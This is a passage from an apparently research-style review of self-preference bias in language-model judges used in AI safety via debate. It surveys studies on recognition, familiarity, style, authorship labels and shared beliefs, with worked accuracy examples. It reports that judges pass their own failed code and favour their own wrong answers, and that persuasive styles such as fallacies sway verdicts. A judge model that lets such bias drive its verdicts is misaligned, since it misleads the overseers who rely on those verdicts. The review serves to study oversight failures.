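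It isn't clear which version such a judge would favour. On code, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more lenient towards its own failures than towards those of GPT-oss-120B, which suggests an advantage for the exact copy. But GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's failures than towards its own. In *M-GATE*, judges favoured their own exact model no more than they favoured their maker's models in general. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle both images and text, found that LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour its successors. The experimenters attributed this to the successors inheriting much of its training pipeline. An old checkpoint serving as judge might likewise favour a newer debater, although no one measured this in a debate.

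Experimenters may overlook the effect of rewriting because it can look like part of the formatting. They might use a second model to translate an argument or shorten one that exceeds the word limit. The argument then keeps the original debater's reasoning but is worded by the second model. If the judge belongs to the same family as the second model, it can become related to one side even when it was related to neither debater before. Using the same model to rewrite both sides' arguments makes the authorship equal again.

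Replacing the critic changes how readily the judge accepts a solution. Suppose the judge's log-odds for accepting a solution are 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The judge then accepts 26.9% of wrong solutions. If the proposer is related to the judge and gets the full bonus of 0.411, this rises to 35.7%. If a hostile critic is the relative instead, the judge accepts only 19.6% of wrong solutions, but its acceptance of correct ones falls from 73.1% to 64.3%. If half the solutions are correct, the total number of errors may hardly change, but the balance between wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions will. If most solutions are wrong, a bonus for the proposer noticeably lowers accuracy.

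Picking the best of several drafts doesn't change which model wrote them, so both sides still had the same author when the two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated each other in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' tournament. But Gemini Pro 1.5 both picked the drafts and judged the debates, so, as with Khan and colleagues' selected arguments, the chosen drafts may have been the ones that matched the judge's preferences.

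The third column of the table also depends on knowing which models are related. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or through distillation, where developers train one model on another's outputs. They say that how to define and measure relatedness is an open question. If an experimenter trains one debater on text from the judge's family and leaves its opponent frozen, the judge could be related to one debater even though all three models started out unrelated.

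## Does the judge react to who wrote a text or to how it reads?

If the judge favors text because its own model wrote it, both copies would get the same bonus and the preference would cancel exactly. A preference based on wording would cancel only to the extent that the two copies use similar wording.

Self-preference has three main explanations. On the recognition account, a judge favours a text because it identifies the text as its own. On the familiarity account, a judge favours text that it finds predictable, and its own text tends to be very predictable. On the style account, a judge favours certain writing habits that its own model shares, such as a way of laying out an answer or hedging a claim. All three could be true at once, and they are hard to separate because a text in the judge's own style is usually both more predictable to the judge and easier for it to recognise.

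### Recognition

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether making a model better at recognising its own text also makes it prefer that text more. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. The researchers then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy without being trained to do so.

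Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. Both models reached over 90% accuracy. Their self-preference also rose, and its relationship with recognition accuracy was roughly linear across the models.

Fine-tuning might have changed something else that affects both measures. As a control, the experimenters trained the same models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length, vowel count or readability of the summaries, and these models fell on the same line. They also checked whether the fine-tuned models had started writing better summaries, and found that judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries.

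Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. Training also made the models more confident in their choices between texts, which could raise their recognition and preference scores together. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, suggest that a model may instead write in a certain style because it considers that style good, "much as a human might emulate an admired author". It would then prefer its own text because of the style, whether or not it recognised the author.

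Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, took the opposite approach and made text harder to recognise. They used QuALITY, the same reading-comprehension dataset as Khan and colleagues' debates, but let the judge read the story. Five models answered multiple-choice questions and gave their reasoning. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong.

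The study focused on what it calls harmful cases, where the judge's own answer is the wrong one. Across about 6,700 of these, the correlation between the judge claiming an answer as its own and preferring it was 0.63. However, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that questions the judge's model got wrong can produce apparent self-preference no matter who wrote the answer.

Next, a model from outside the experiment replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. The edits don't seem to have made the answers worse, because human raters considered the two versions equal in quality across 500 examples. The edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

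This shows that a judge reacts to small details of its own wording, but not that it does so because it recognizes the text as its own. Mahbub and Feng took the idea of swapping words from tools for detecting machine-written text, which work because small edits make a model's own text noticeably less predictable to it. Swapping two words therefore makes the text less familiar to the judge as well as harder to recognize.

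In their next experiment, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Recognition and harmful self-preference both rose, although self-preference should have fallen further if style were the whole explanation. They attribute the rise to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once the styles matched. This also makes the 0.63 correlation harder to interpret, since a judge asked which answer it wrote may instead choose the one it agrees with.

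In one experiment, the judge's model wrote the reasoning for its rival's answer, and the rival wrote the reasoning for the judge's answer, so style and agreement favored opposite answers. The three larger models became more likely to choose the rival's correct answer when the reasoning for it was in their own words, while the two smaller models became less likely to. This experiment is the closest of the set to an assigned-answer debate, because each model argues for an answer it didn't choose. It suggests that a strong judge's preference for its own wording can outweigh its original opinion.

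### Familiarity

Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when a model can predict the text more easily. If a model gives each word of a text a probability of one quarter, the text's perplexity is 4. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it, and that self-preference is a side effect of this.

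They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For each of eight judges, they measured how often the judge agreed with people in pairs that included one of its own answers:

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own}\mid\text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other}\mid\text{people prefer other}).$$

GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer, a difference of 0.52. Answer quality may explain some of this difference. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these pairs and the other answer in 278, so the pairs in that smaller group may have been unusually close and hard to judge.

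Wataoka and colleagues then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's choices within each group. They could do this for six of the eight judges. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. These four also treated their own text and other models' text about equally once perplexity was controlled for, as the familiarity account predicts.

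The main gap in this evidence is GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because its perplexities couldn't be obtained. There is also an exception among the four: oasst-pythia-12b, an older open model, strongly favoured low-perplexity answers but slightly underrated its own, which familiarity alone doesn't explain.

*Who Judges Matters* provides newer evidence for the familiarity account. Its judges gave each token of text from their own family a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for text from other families. Controlling for this difference removed 61% of the family preference. Controlling for similarity of style removed none of it, but that measure captured only broad similarities in meaning and style. It would have missed habits such as using lists or hedging, so the result doesn't rule out the style account.

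Pombal and colleagues compared recognition and familiarity and found more support for recognition. They asked nine open-weight judges to say, for each of their own outputs, whether they had written it, then measured how often the judges wrongly passed outputs that had failed. On a coding benchmark, judges passed their own failures 1.88 times as often as those of unrelated models when they recognised the output as their own, and 0.72 times as often when they didn't. The difference was smaller on medical conversations (1.01 against 0.78) and smaller still on an instruction-following benchmark (1.16 against 1.09).

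They also divided the outputs into four groups by perplexity. If familiarity explained the bias, judges should treat their own and other models' code alike when both are equally predictable. But even among the most predictable quarter of outputs, judges passed their own failed code 1.48 times as often as failed code from unrelated models (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). The estimates for less predictable code were too uncertain to be useful (one was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44).

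The judges' approval may have led to recognition, rather than the reverse. A judge that finds a piece of code convincing may be more willing to claim it as its own. The ratio also varied with length. On code, it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own outputs and 5.32 for the longest.

### Style

If self-preference comes from wording, putting both texts into the same style should reduce it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of general chatbot requests. They measured bias as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other models gives those answers. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in an "attractive" style, and the judges compared them again.

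In a contest between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting reduced the larger model's bias towards its own answers from 3.3 percentage points to 1.4, a 58% drop. It reduced the smaller model's bias from 18.7 points to 7.2, a 61% drop.

The result for the smaller model is more convincing, because the larger model's bias fell by 1.9 points, which is less than the effect of changing the panel. Chen and colleagues normally included DeepSeek-V3 in the panel, but left it out here because it had done the rewriting. That change alone had moved each model's estimated bias by 2.9 points from the main experiment's values of 0.4 and 21.6 points.

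Rewriting changes a text's style, how familiar it is and how recognisable it is, so the experiment shows that much of the bias depends on wording but not which account is right. The remaining 40% or so could come from the content of the answers, or from traces of the original wording left after the rewrite. Chen and colleagues also found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. That fits any explanation based on wording, since models trained on the same examples should write more alike.

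Mahbub and Feng found a similar effect in code. They rewrote the judges' own solutions in a different programming style but kept the results the same on every test. The judges then recognised their solutions less often and became more accurate in harmful cases.

Rewriting reduced self-preference in these experiments, although paraphrasing the rival's answer increased it on QuALITY. One difference is who did the rewriting. When the judge's own model paraphrases the rival's answer, the judge's answer stays in the style the judge favours. The questions also differed. Many AlpacaEval requests have no single right answer, so a judge's beliefs give it less reason to side with one answer. QuALITY questions do have a right answer, as do the questions in most debate experiments, so rewriting both sides' arguments might remove less of the bias in a debate than it did on AlpacaEval.

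### Telling the judge who wrote what

Telling the judge who wrote a text is a more direct test of whether it reacts to authorship. Lehr and colleagues show that models can react strongly to identity even when there is no text to judge. They asked models to match positive and negative words with one of two model names. When used through its public website, GPT-4o matched its own name with the positive words and Claude's with the negative ones about 90% of the time.

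When Lehr and colleagues accessed GPT-4o through its programming interface, this preference disappeared and the figure fell to 51%. They suspected that the model wasn't given its name there, because the website's hidden instructions weren't included. When they assigned it an identity, the preference followed that identity. Telling it that it was ChatGPT brought the figure back up to 91%, while telling it that it was Claude reduced the figure to 0.4%, meaning it almost always favoured Claude.

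*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on a judging task that contained no model-written text. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, and repeated this 30 times. A selection could therefore reveal a model's taste but not its writing style. A simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

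The same ten models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. On average, the other eight rated their own selections 0.003 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). This average may hide differences between judges, because the size and direction of the bias varied a lot in an analysis of all ten.

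When the experimenters added labels, judges scored selections labeled "your own selection" 0.29 to 0.57 points higher than those labeled "another language model", depending on the quality being rated and whether or not the label was true. With the same label, judges gave their own selections and other models' selections nearly identical scores. Judges react to what they are told about authorship, but on average they showed no preference for their own work when it had no label and no distinctive wording.

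Ansari and colleagues got a different result in a medical experiment where judges ranked full written answers. On 200 of the questions, judges ranked their own answers 1.24 places higher than other judges did when the names were hidden, and 1.15 places higher when they were shown. Showing the names reduced self-preference by 0.094 places, or about 8% (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.148 places). Ansari and colleagues conclude that judges mainly respond to features of the answers, such as style, formatting or reasoning conventions.

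The two experiments used different kinds of labels, which may explain their opposite results. Chae and colleagues told the judge that a selection was its own, whereas Ansari and colleagues attached a model's name. A judge that doesn't know its own name, like GPT-4o in Lehr and colleagues' experiment, couldn't tell from such a label which answer it had written. Judges that do know their names might try to correct for favouritism. There is no direct evidence for either possibility.

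### A taste that all models share

Some apparent self-preference may be a preference for model-written text in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between two descriptions of a product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by one of the same five models.

All five models strongly preferred model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so only 36% of the time. To test for self-preference beyond this shared preference, Żatuchin estimated how much the judges as a group liked each model's text and how much each judge liked model text in general. He then checked whether judges chose their own model's text more often than these two factors predicted.

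Across all three tasks, the models' extra preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). A model preferred its own text more strongly than the other models did in only 4 of 15 cases. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 3 points or less.

This is hard to reconcile with the 6.7-point family preference in *Who Judges Matters*, unless the effect depends on the task. Laurito and colleagues always compared a model's writing with a person's, and that contrast may have been so obvious that differences between models hardly mattered. They also used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Żatuchin's result is good evidence against assuming that every judge has a large bias towards its own text, but Ansari and colleagues still measured a clear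 bias in current models.

Żatuchin applied the same method to an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. The extra preference for a model's own text was 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question also gives that model's answer, so the experiment couldn't separate a preference for the model's own text from a preference for its own answer.

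### How much would cancel between copies?

Labeling both debaters as copies of the judge affects both sides equally, so the effect cancels out. Most debate experiments don't use such labels, and without them the bias must come from the texts themselves.

This makes even the recognition account less reassuring than it first appears. What matters to a judge is how likely it thinks it is that its own model wrote a text, and that can differ between two texts by the same author. Call this probability $r$, and let $w_r$ be the bonus for a text that the judge is certain is its own. If the bonus grows in proportion to $r$, what remains between two copies is

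$$w_r(r_A-r_B).$$

Suppose the full bonus is 0.5 in log-odds, and the judge is 90% sure that it wrote one argument but only 60% sure about the other. The first argument gets an advantage of 0.15, which would let it win 54% of otherwise even debates. Mahbub and Feng's experiment suggests that such differences in recognition are realistic, because changing two words reduced recognition. The advantage would disappear if the judge recognised both copies perfectly or recognised neither. GPT-4 came close to the second case in Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, where it almost never claimed a summary as its own when it saw only one at a time.

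If the judge favors text that reads as familiar, using two copies of one model cancels only the average advantage of the judge's own text, and one copy's argument may still be more familiar than the other's. In *Who Judges Matters*, controlling for familiarity lowered the family coefficient by 0.183 in log-odds, which gives a rough idea of how much this difference could matter. If familiarity caused that whole drop, and the two copies' arguments differed in familiarity as much as texts from different families usually do, the more familiar argument would win at most about 55% of otherwise even debates. Two copies' arguments should normally differ less than that, though a judge with more consistent verdicts might react more strongly to the difference.

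If the judge reacts to style, most of the bias that Chen and colleagues removed by rewriting should also cancel in self-play, because copies share most of their writing habits. Any remaining bias depends on whether defending a particular answer or playing a particular role changes how the model writes.

Using a judge from another model family would not necessarily remove these differences. If models share a preference for certain kinds of text, as Żatuchin's analysis suggests, an unrelated judge could favour the same argument as a related one.

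Some of what looks like self-preference in ordinary experiments may also be the judge favoring texts that agree with its own opinion, as Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing test suggests. This effect wouldn't cancel out between two copies of one model, because only one of them defends that opinion.

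## Can two copies of one model write in ways the judge favours unequally?

A copy's writing can depend on the answer it defends, its role and any extra instructions it gets. Each of these could make one copy's arguments more familiar to the judge than the other's.

In the earlier worked example, the familiarity gap helped each side equally often and lowered judge accuracy from 84.1% to 76.0%. The result is different if the gap tends to favour one side. Let $m$ be the average gap, with positive values helping the correct side, and leave everything else in the example unchanged. Judge accuracy is then

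$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+m}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Accuracy falls to 63.8% if the average familiarity gap is 0.5 against the correct side, and rises to 85.6% if it is 0.5 in that side's favour, which is slightly better than with no gap at all. So a judge can score well on a test because of its bias, then do badly on questions where the bias favours the wrong side.

Pooling many debates on each question removes only the random part of the gap. If argument strength varies only from question to question, pooling would return accuracy to 84.1% when the average gap is zero, but would bring it to only 69.1% when the average gap is 0.5 against the correct side.

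An average gap of 0.5 may be unrealistically large. A gap of 0.183, the rough figure taken earlier from *Who Judges Matters*, would give an accuracy of 71.8% or 79.9%, depending on its direction. No study appears to have measured the gap between two copies of one model in a debate, so the evidence about its size and direction is indirect.

### The answer each copy defends

A model often favours one answer to a question, and in an assigned-answer debate only one copy defends that answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects persuasiveness. Its questions were mostly moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, so the study could measure how persuasive each debater was but not how accurate the judge was.

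Carro and colleagues asked four models to take a clear position on each of 300 questions, five times over. They treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded each question and dropped it if any of the four models changed its answer, which left 145 questions. The models rarely changed their answers when asked the same question repeatedly, but the researchers describe this method as a relatively weak way to measure belief.

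The four models were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Every model debated every other, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each debate had three rounds of about 200 words per turn. In the simultaneous format, the debaters swapped answers and the judge read the arguments in both orders. o3 was the most persuasive, winning 69% of its debates against GPT-4o, 61% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other three were closer together. Claude Sonnet 4 won 56% against GPT-4o and 63% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and GPT-4o won 56% against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

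Carro and colleagues then calculated two Elo ratings for each model, one for debates where it defended its own belief and one for debates where it argued against that belief. All four models rated higher when they defended their own belief. In a separate format where the debaters took turns, the difference was small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and larger for the other two, so the difference didn't depend only on how persuasive a model was overall.

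This suggests that in self-play, the copy defending the model's belief would have an advantage over the other copy. But it doesn't show that this copy would write better, because it may just have the easier answer to defend. One question was whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. The models answered no, which is also much easier to defend, whatever a debater believes.

The verdicts give some support to this explanation. The judge gave 24 verdicts on each question in the simultaneous debates, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same answer. Since the debaters swapped answers, a judge who always picked the more skilful debater would have chosen each answer 12 times. If the judge had chosen at random, the more common answer would have received about 58% of the verdicts on average. The answer being defended therefore mattered a great deal, whichever model defended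 it. Carro and colleagues suspect the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part.

Another of their experiments is closer to self-play, because it compared texts by the same model. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments on the same question, one that a model had written for its own belief and one that it had written against that belief. GPT-5-chat did not know which model had written them or what that model believed. For all four models, it judged the arguments against the model's belief to be clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

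An authorship bonus can't explain this preference, because both texts in a pair had the same author. The experiment is therefore the best available evidence that two copies of a model can write arguments that a judge rates unequally. Carro and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, so the experiment doesn't show that familiarity was the reason. The arguments against the model's belief may instead have been better written. An unpopular answer needs more explanation and evidence to sound credible, so a model defending one may supply more of both.

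Carro and colleagues suggest a comparison with human liars, who have to work harder than people telling the truth and often give longer, more elaborate accounts. They say it's unclear whether this applies to language models. The prompts in the turn-taking debates may also have contributed, because they described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, although the real judge had no such outlook. A model arguing against its belief was therefore told that the judge's outlook favoured its side, which could have changed how it wrote.

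The two findings point in opposite directions but are compatible, because the judges had different tasks. The debate judge had to decide which answer was right, so its verdict could depend on the answer as well as the writing. GPT-5-chat assessed the writing itself, which is closer to what the familiarity term describes. If its preference did reflect familiarity, the gap would favour the answer the debaters' model doesn't believe, which would usually be the wrong one on factual questions that the model usually gets right.

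Suppose the debaters' model is right on 80% of questions, the average familiarity gap is 0.5, and the correct answer is equally easy to defend whether or not the model believes it. The judge's overall accuracy is then 81.2% if the gap favours the copy defending the model's belief, and 68.2% if it favours the other copy. In the first case, however, accuracy is only 63.8% on the questions the model gets wrong, which are the ones where a supervisor most needs the debate to work.

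### Proposing and opposing

Some debates give the two copies different roles as well as different answers. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models held 60 cross-play debates on six policy motions, with one model proposing the motion and the other opposing it. The motions came from school debating championships, and the researchers gave each side an explicit burden of proof to make the contest fair. A jury of AI judges picked the opposition as the winner in 43 of the 60 debates (71.7%).

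Differences in skill are unlikely to explain this, because nearly every model proposed six times and opposed six times. Neither side could see the other's speech from the current round, so the opposition didn't have the last word. Both sides also had to follow the same templates for an opening speech with claims and supporting evidence, a rebuttal that quoted the opponent's claims, and a final speech that weighed the main disagreements.

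The chance of a fair coin landing heads at least 43 times in 60 flips is less than one in a thousand. But the debates weren't independent, because there were about ten on each motion. If a few motions were hard to defend, the opposition could have won most of the debates without the judges favouring its role.

Prasad and Nguyen call the opposition's advantage unexplained and don't rely on the jury for their main findings, which concern how confident the debaters were of winning. The jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, and judges sometimes gave a different verdict when shown the same debate again. Without human experts, Prasad and Nguyen could not check who had really won.

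The study also included 180 debates between copies of the same model, but the jury judged only the debates between different models. Having judges assess the same-model transcripts would directly test whether the opposing copy has an advantage.

If the advantage is real, it could come from a difference in how hard the two sides' tasks are. Someone who proposes a policy has to show that it would work, while an opponent may only need to raise a serious doubt. The debaters were told that the judge would scrutinise causal claims and question hidden assumptions, which is harder on the side that makes more claims. The opposition's arguments would then be stronger by the jury's standards, which is different from being more familiar. A more attacking style probably isn't enough to win. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, models attacked their opponents slightly more when arguing against their own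 beliefs, yet they were less persuasive.

The two debaters' texts differ more in proposer-critic debate. The proposer works through a problem from scratch, while the critic may quote a single step and explain why it fails.

Either the solution or the criticism could be more predictable to the judge model. The solution may resemble what that model would write for the same problem. But the criticism repeats words from a solution that the judge has just read, and language models usually predict repeated words more easily. The solution might therefore have lower perplexity when the judge model reads each text separately, while the criticism might have lower perplexity when it reads the whole transcript. No debate experiment seems to have tested this.

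Suppose the 71.7% win rate carried over to a critic who always objects. In an otherwise even contest, that rate corresponds to a role advantage of 0.93 in log-odds. In the earlier proposer-critic example, this advantage would reduce the share of correct solutions the judge accepts from 73.1% to 51.8%, and the share of wrong ones from 26.9% to 12.7%. Overall accuracy would fall only from 73.1% to 69.5% if half the solutions were correct, but to 58.9% if 80% were.

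### A style that only one side uses

Copies in the same role can still write in different styles. An experimenter might give one copy an extra instruction, or one copy might happen to use technical language in its first speech and keep using it. Chance differences favour neither answer on average, but an instruction that always goes to the copy defending the wrong answer could shift the average gap.

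Small changes to a prompt can noticeably affect a model's stated confidence. In Prasad and Nguyen's self-play debates, telling the models that they had exactly a 50% chance of winning lowered their average initial confidence from 64.1% to 50.0%. Both copies got the same information, though, and stated their confidence privately, so the result doesn't show whether the change would make one copy's speeches more persuasive than the other's.

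The clearest test of a one-sided style used human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, created debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side first described the case, then argued for its accusation and finally rebutted the other side. The experimenters made a plain version of each debate, then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four styles:

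- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to one early fact and judges everything else against it.
- **Verbosity:** the debater writes at greater length and adds another supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** the debater uses faulty reasoning, such as misrepresenting the opponent's position or presenting only two options when there are more.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or technical language.

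They applied each style to each side and made two versions every time. With the four plain debates, this gave 68 debates in total.

The final analysis covered 369 people. Each read one debate without seeing the original story, chose which side was accusing the culprit, and earned a bonus if they were right. Of these, 297 read a debate in which one side used a special style, and 174 (58.6%) chose that side. They chose it 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

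Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues estimate that the styles shifted people's choices by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant. The overall shift was 0.366 in log-odds. In the worked example, an average gap of that size would give a judge accuracy of 67.3% if the wrong side always used the style and 83.3% if the correct side always did.

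The estimate assumes that a style helps both speakers equally, but in the raw results it seemed to help only the second speaker. In the plain debates, 70.8% of people chose the first speaker. When the first speaker had a special style, 66.9% did. When the second speaker had one, the second speaker's share rose from 29.2% to 50.3%. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so the difference could be due to chance, but a style might mainly help a side that would otherwise lose.

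The experiment also didn't completely separate style from argument strength. The verbose version included another reason and more facts, so people may have preferred it because it made a better case. The opponent's speeches stayed the same after the rewriting, so the opponent couldn't point out a new fallacy or explain that the jargon added nothing. In a real self-play debate, the other copy could do both, which might reduce the effect.

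People who noticed the style were less likely to follow it. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were hardly more accurate at naming the culprit (52% against 51%). This isn't surprising, because the experimenters gave the style to the correct side as often as to the wrong side, so distrusting it would lead a judge away from some correct answers as well as some wrong ones.

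The size of this effect can't be applied to model judges. Before recruiting people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested the debates on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. They kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model switched to the side with the special style and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated the debate again. The final set therefore shows that style can change a model's verdict, but not how often it would do so in debates that weren't selected this way. The selection may also have increased the effect on people.

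People and models may also react to different features. A technical phrase could impress a person because it sounds authoritative, while a model judge might respond to how predictable the phrase is. Their biases can even run in opposite directions. People in this experiment identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but 41% of the time when it spoke second. In Carro and colleagues' turn-taking debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. The second speaker had the last word in both experiments, although the topics were different.

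## Can a belief shared by judge and debaters decide which answer wins?

Using copies of one model as debaters leaves the judge's prior unchanged. A judge related to the debaters may share their opinion when that opinion is wrong. In that case, the copy defending the correct answer starts at a disadvantage, however well it writes.

If a judge favors an answer because it shares the debaters' belief, that may not count as self-preference. Most self-preference experiments don't separate the two, because a model that judges its own answer is also judging an answer it probably believes.

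### Favouring an author or agreeing with an answer

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided arguments about quality by using tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Picking a different winner each time also counted as a tie.

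The study separates legitimate self-preference, where a judge prefers its own correct answer, from harmful self-preference, where it prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one. Stronger models picked their own answers more often and were usually right to do so. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it picked its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked it 86% of the time, compared with 73% on factual questions.

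These figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one of the two. If it is wrong in 4 of every 100 such pairs, a judge that picks it in 86% of those cases adds only three or four bad choices to more than 90 good ones. Across the eleven judges, the more capable ones made fewer mistakes but tended to show more harmful self-preference, so they were less likely to abandon a wrong answer of their own. The rise in harmful self-preference with ability was clearest in mathematics and factual knowledge.

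The 86% figure doesn't show why the model picked its own answer. It might have liked the text, believed the answer or been unable to tell which answer was right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tried to isolate the effect of authorship by changing the author while keeping the question the same. For a question where the judge's answer was wrong and a rival's was right, the experimenters recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with a wrong answer from a third model and recorded the probability again. The self-preference that remains is

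$$\Delta s = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R),$$

where $s_J$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for the first answer in the brackets, $o_J$ is the judge's own wrong answer, $o_K$ is the replacement and $o_R$ is the rival's correct answer. If several other models had also answered wrongly, the experimenters averaged over their answers.

They applied this test to reproductions of four earlier experiments, by Chen, Wei and colleagues; Chen, Wang and colleagues; Panickssery and colleagues; and Mahbub and Feng. On QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance on average, 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models'. Overall, 44% of the experiments showed no bias or negative bias after this correction, and about half lost statistical significance.

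The paper's headline figure is harder to interpret. In the introduction, 89.6% is the average share of measured self-preference explained by the judge's uncertainty, but in the abstract the same figure refers to the results that remained significant. The individual results suggest that the share varies a lot between judges. On AlpacaEval, where "wrong" means that other models rated the answer worse, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed no bias towards their own answers. The 7B, 14B and 32B versions showed biases of 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. For the 32B model, more than half of the original 22.3% remained.

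If judges often vote for wrong answers regardless of who wrote them, much of what earlier experiments called self-preference would still occur in a debate between two copies of one model.

The remaining self-preference could reflect either uncertainty or belief. A judge that can't tell which answer is right makes more mistakes without consistently favouring either side, while a judge that believes the wrong answer consistently favours the debater defending it. The Llama results fit uncertainty, because those judges gave their own answer less than the 50% chance it would get from random guessing. But Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer 86% of the time, and under Chen, Wei and colleagues' rules for ties, a judge guessing at random would do so at most a third of the time. This suggests that Qwen2.5-72B definitely leaned towards its own answer.

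The replacement test doesn't fully separate authorship from belief either. The third model's answer had to be wrong, but it could differ from the wrong answer it replaced. If the two answers were the same, a judge that believed that answer would tend to vote for it whichever model wrote it. But if they differed, the judge might have rejected the third model's answer out of disagreement, and the test would count that as self-preference.

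*Who Judges Matters* reports a family preference, which the experimenters found again when they repeated the judging with uncompressed versions of the models. This preference is ambiguous in the same way, because related judges may share opinions about what a good answer should contain as well as a preference for certain wording.

### What a shared error costs

An example shows why it matters whether the judge and the debaters' model make the same mistakes. Suppose each model would answer 80% of questions correctly on its own. Suppose also that the judge leans towards its own answer by 1.5 in log-odds, and that the debate shifts the log-odds by 1 towards the correct answer. Each debate has only two candidate answers, so if both models are wrong, they favour the same answer.

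If the judge starts out right, the log-odds for the correct answer are 2.5, and it picks that answer 92.4% of the time. If it starts out wrong, they are −0.5, and it picks the correct answer 37.8% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 92.4\% + 0.2 \times 37.8\% \approx 81.5\%.$$

This total doesn't depend on which questions the debaters' model gets wrong, but the judge's accuracy on those questions does. If the judge shares a fraction $c$ of that model's errors, its accuracy on those questions is $92.4 - 54.7c$ percent.

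| Share of the debaters' errors that the judge shares | Accuracy when the debaters' model is right | Accuracy when the debaters' model is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 85.6% | 65.1% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 92.4% | 37.8% | 81.5% |

An experimenter who reported only overall accuracy couldn't tell these three judges apart, even though they differ widely on the questions where debate is most needed.

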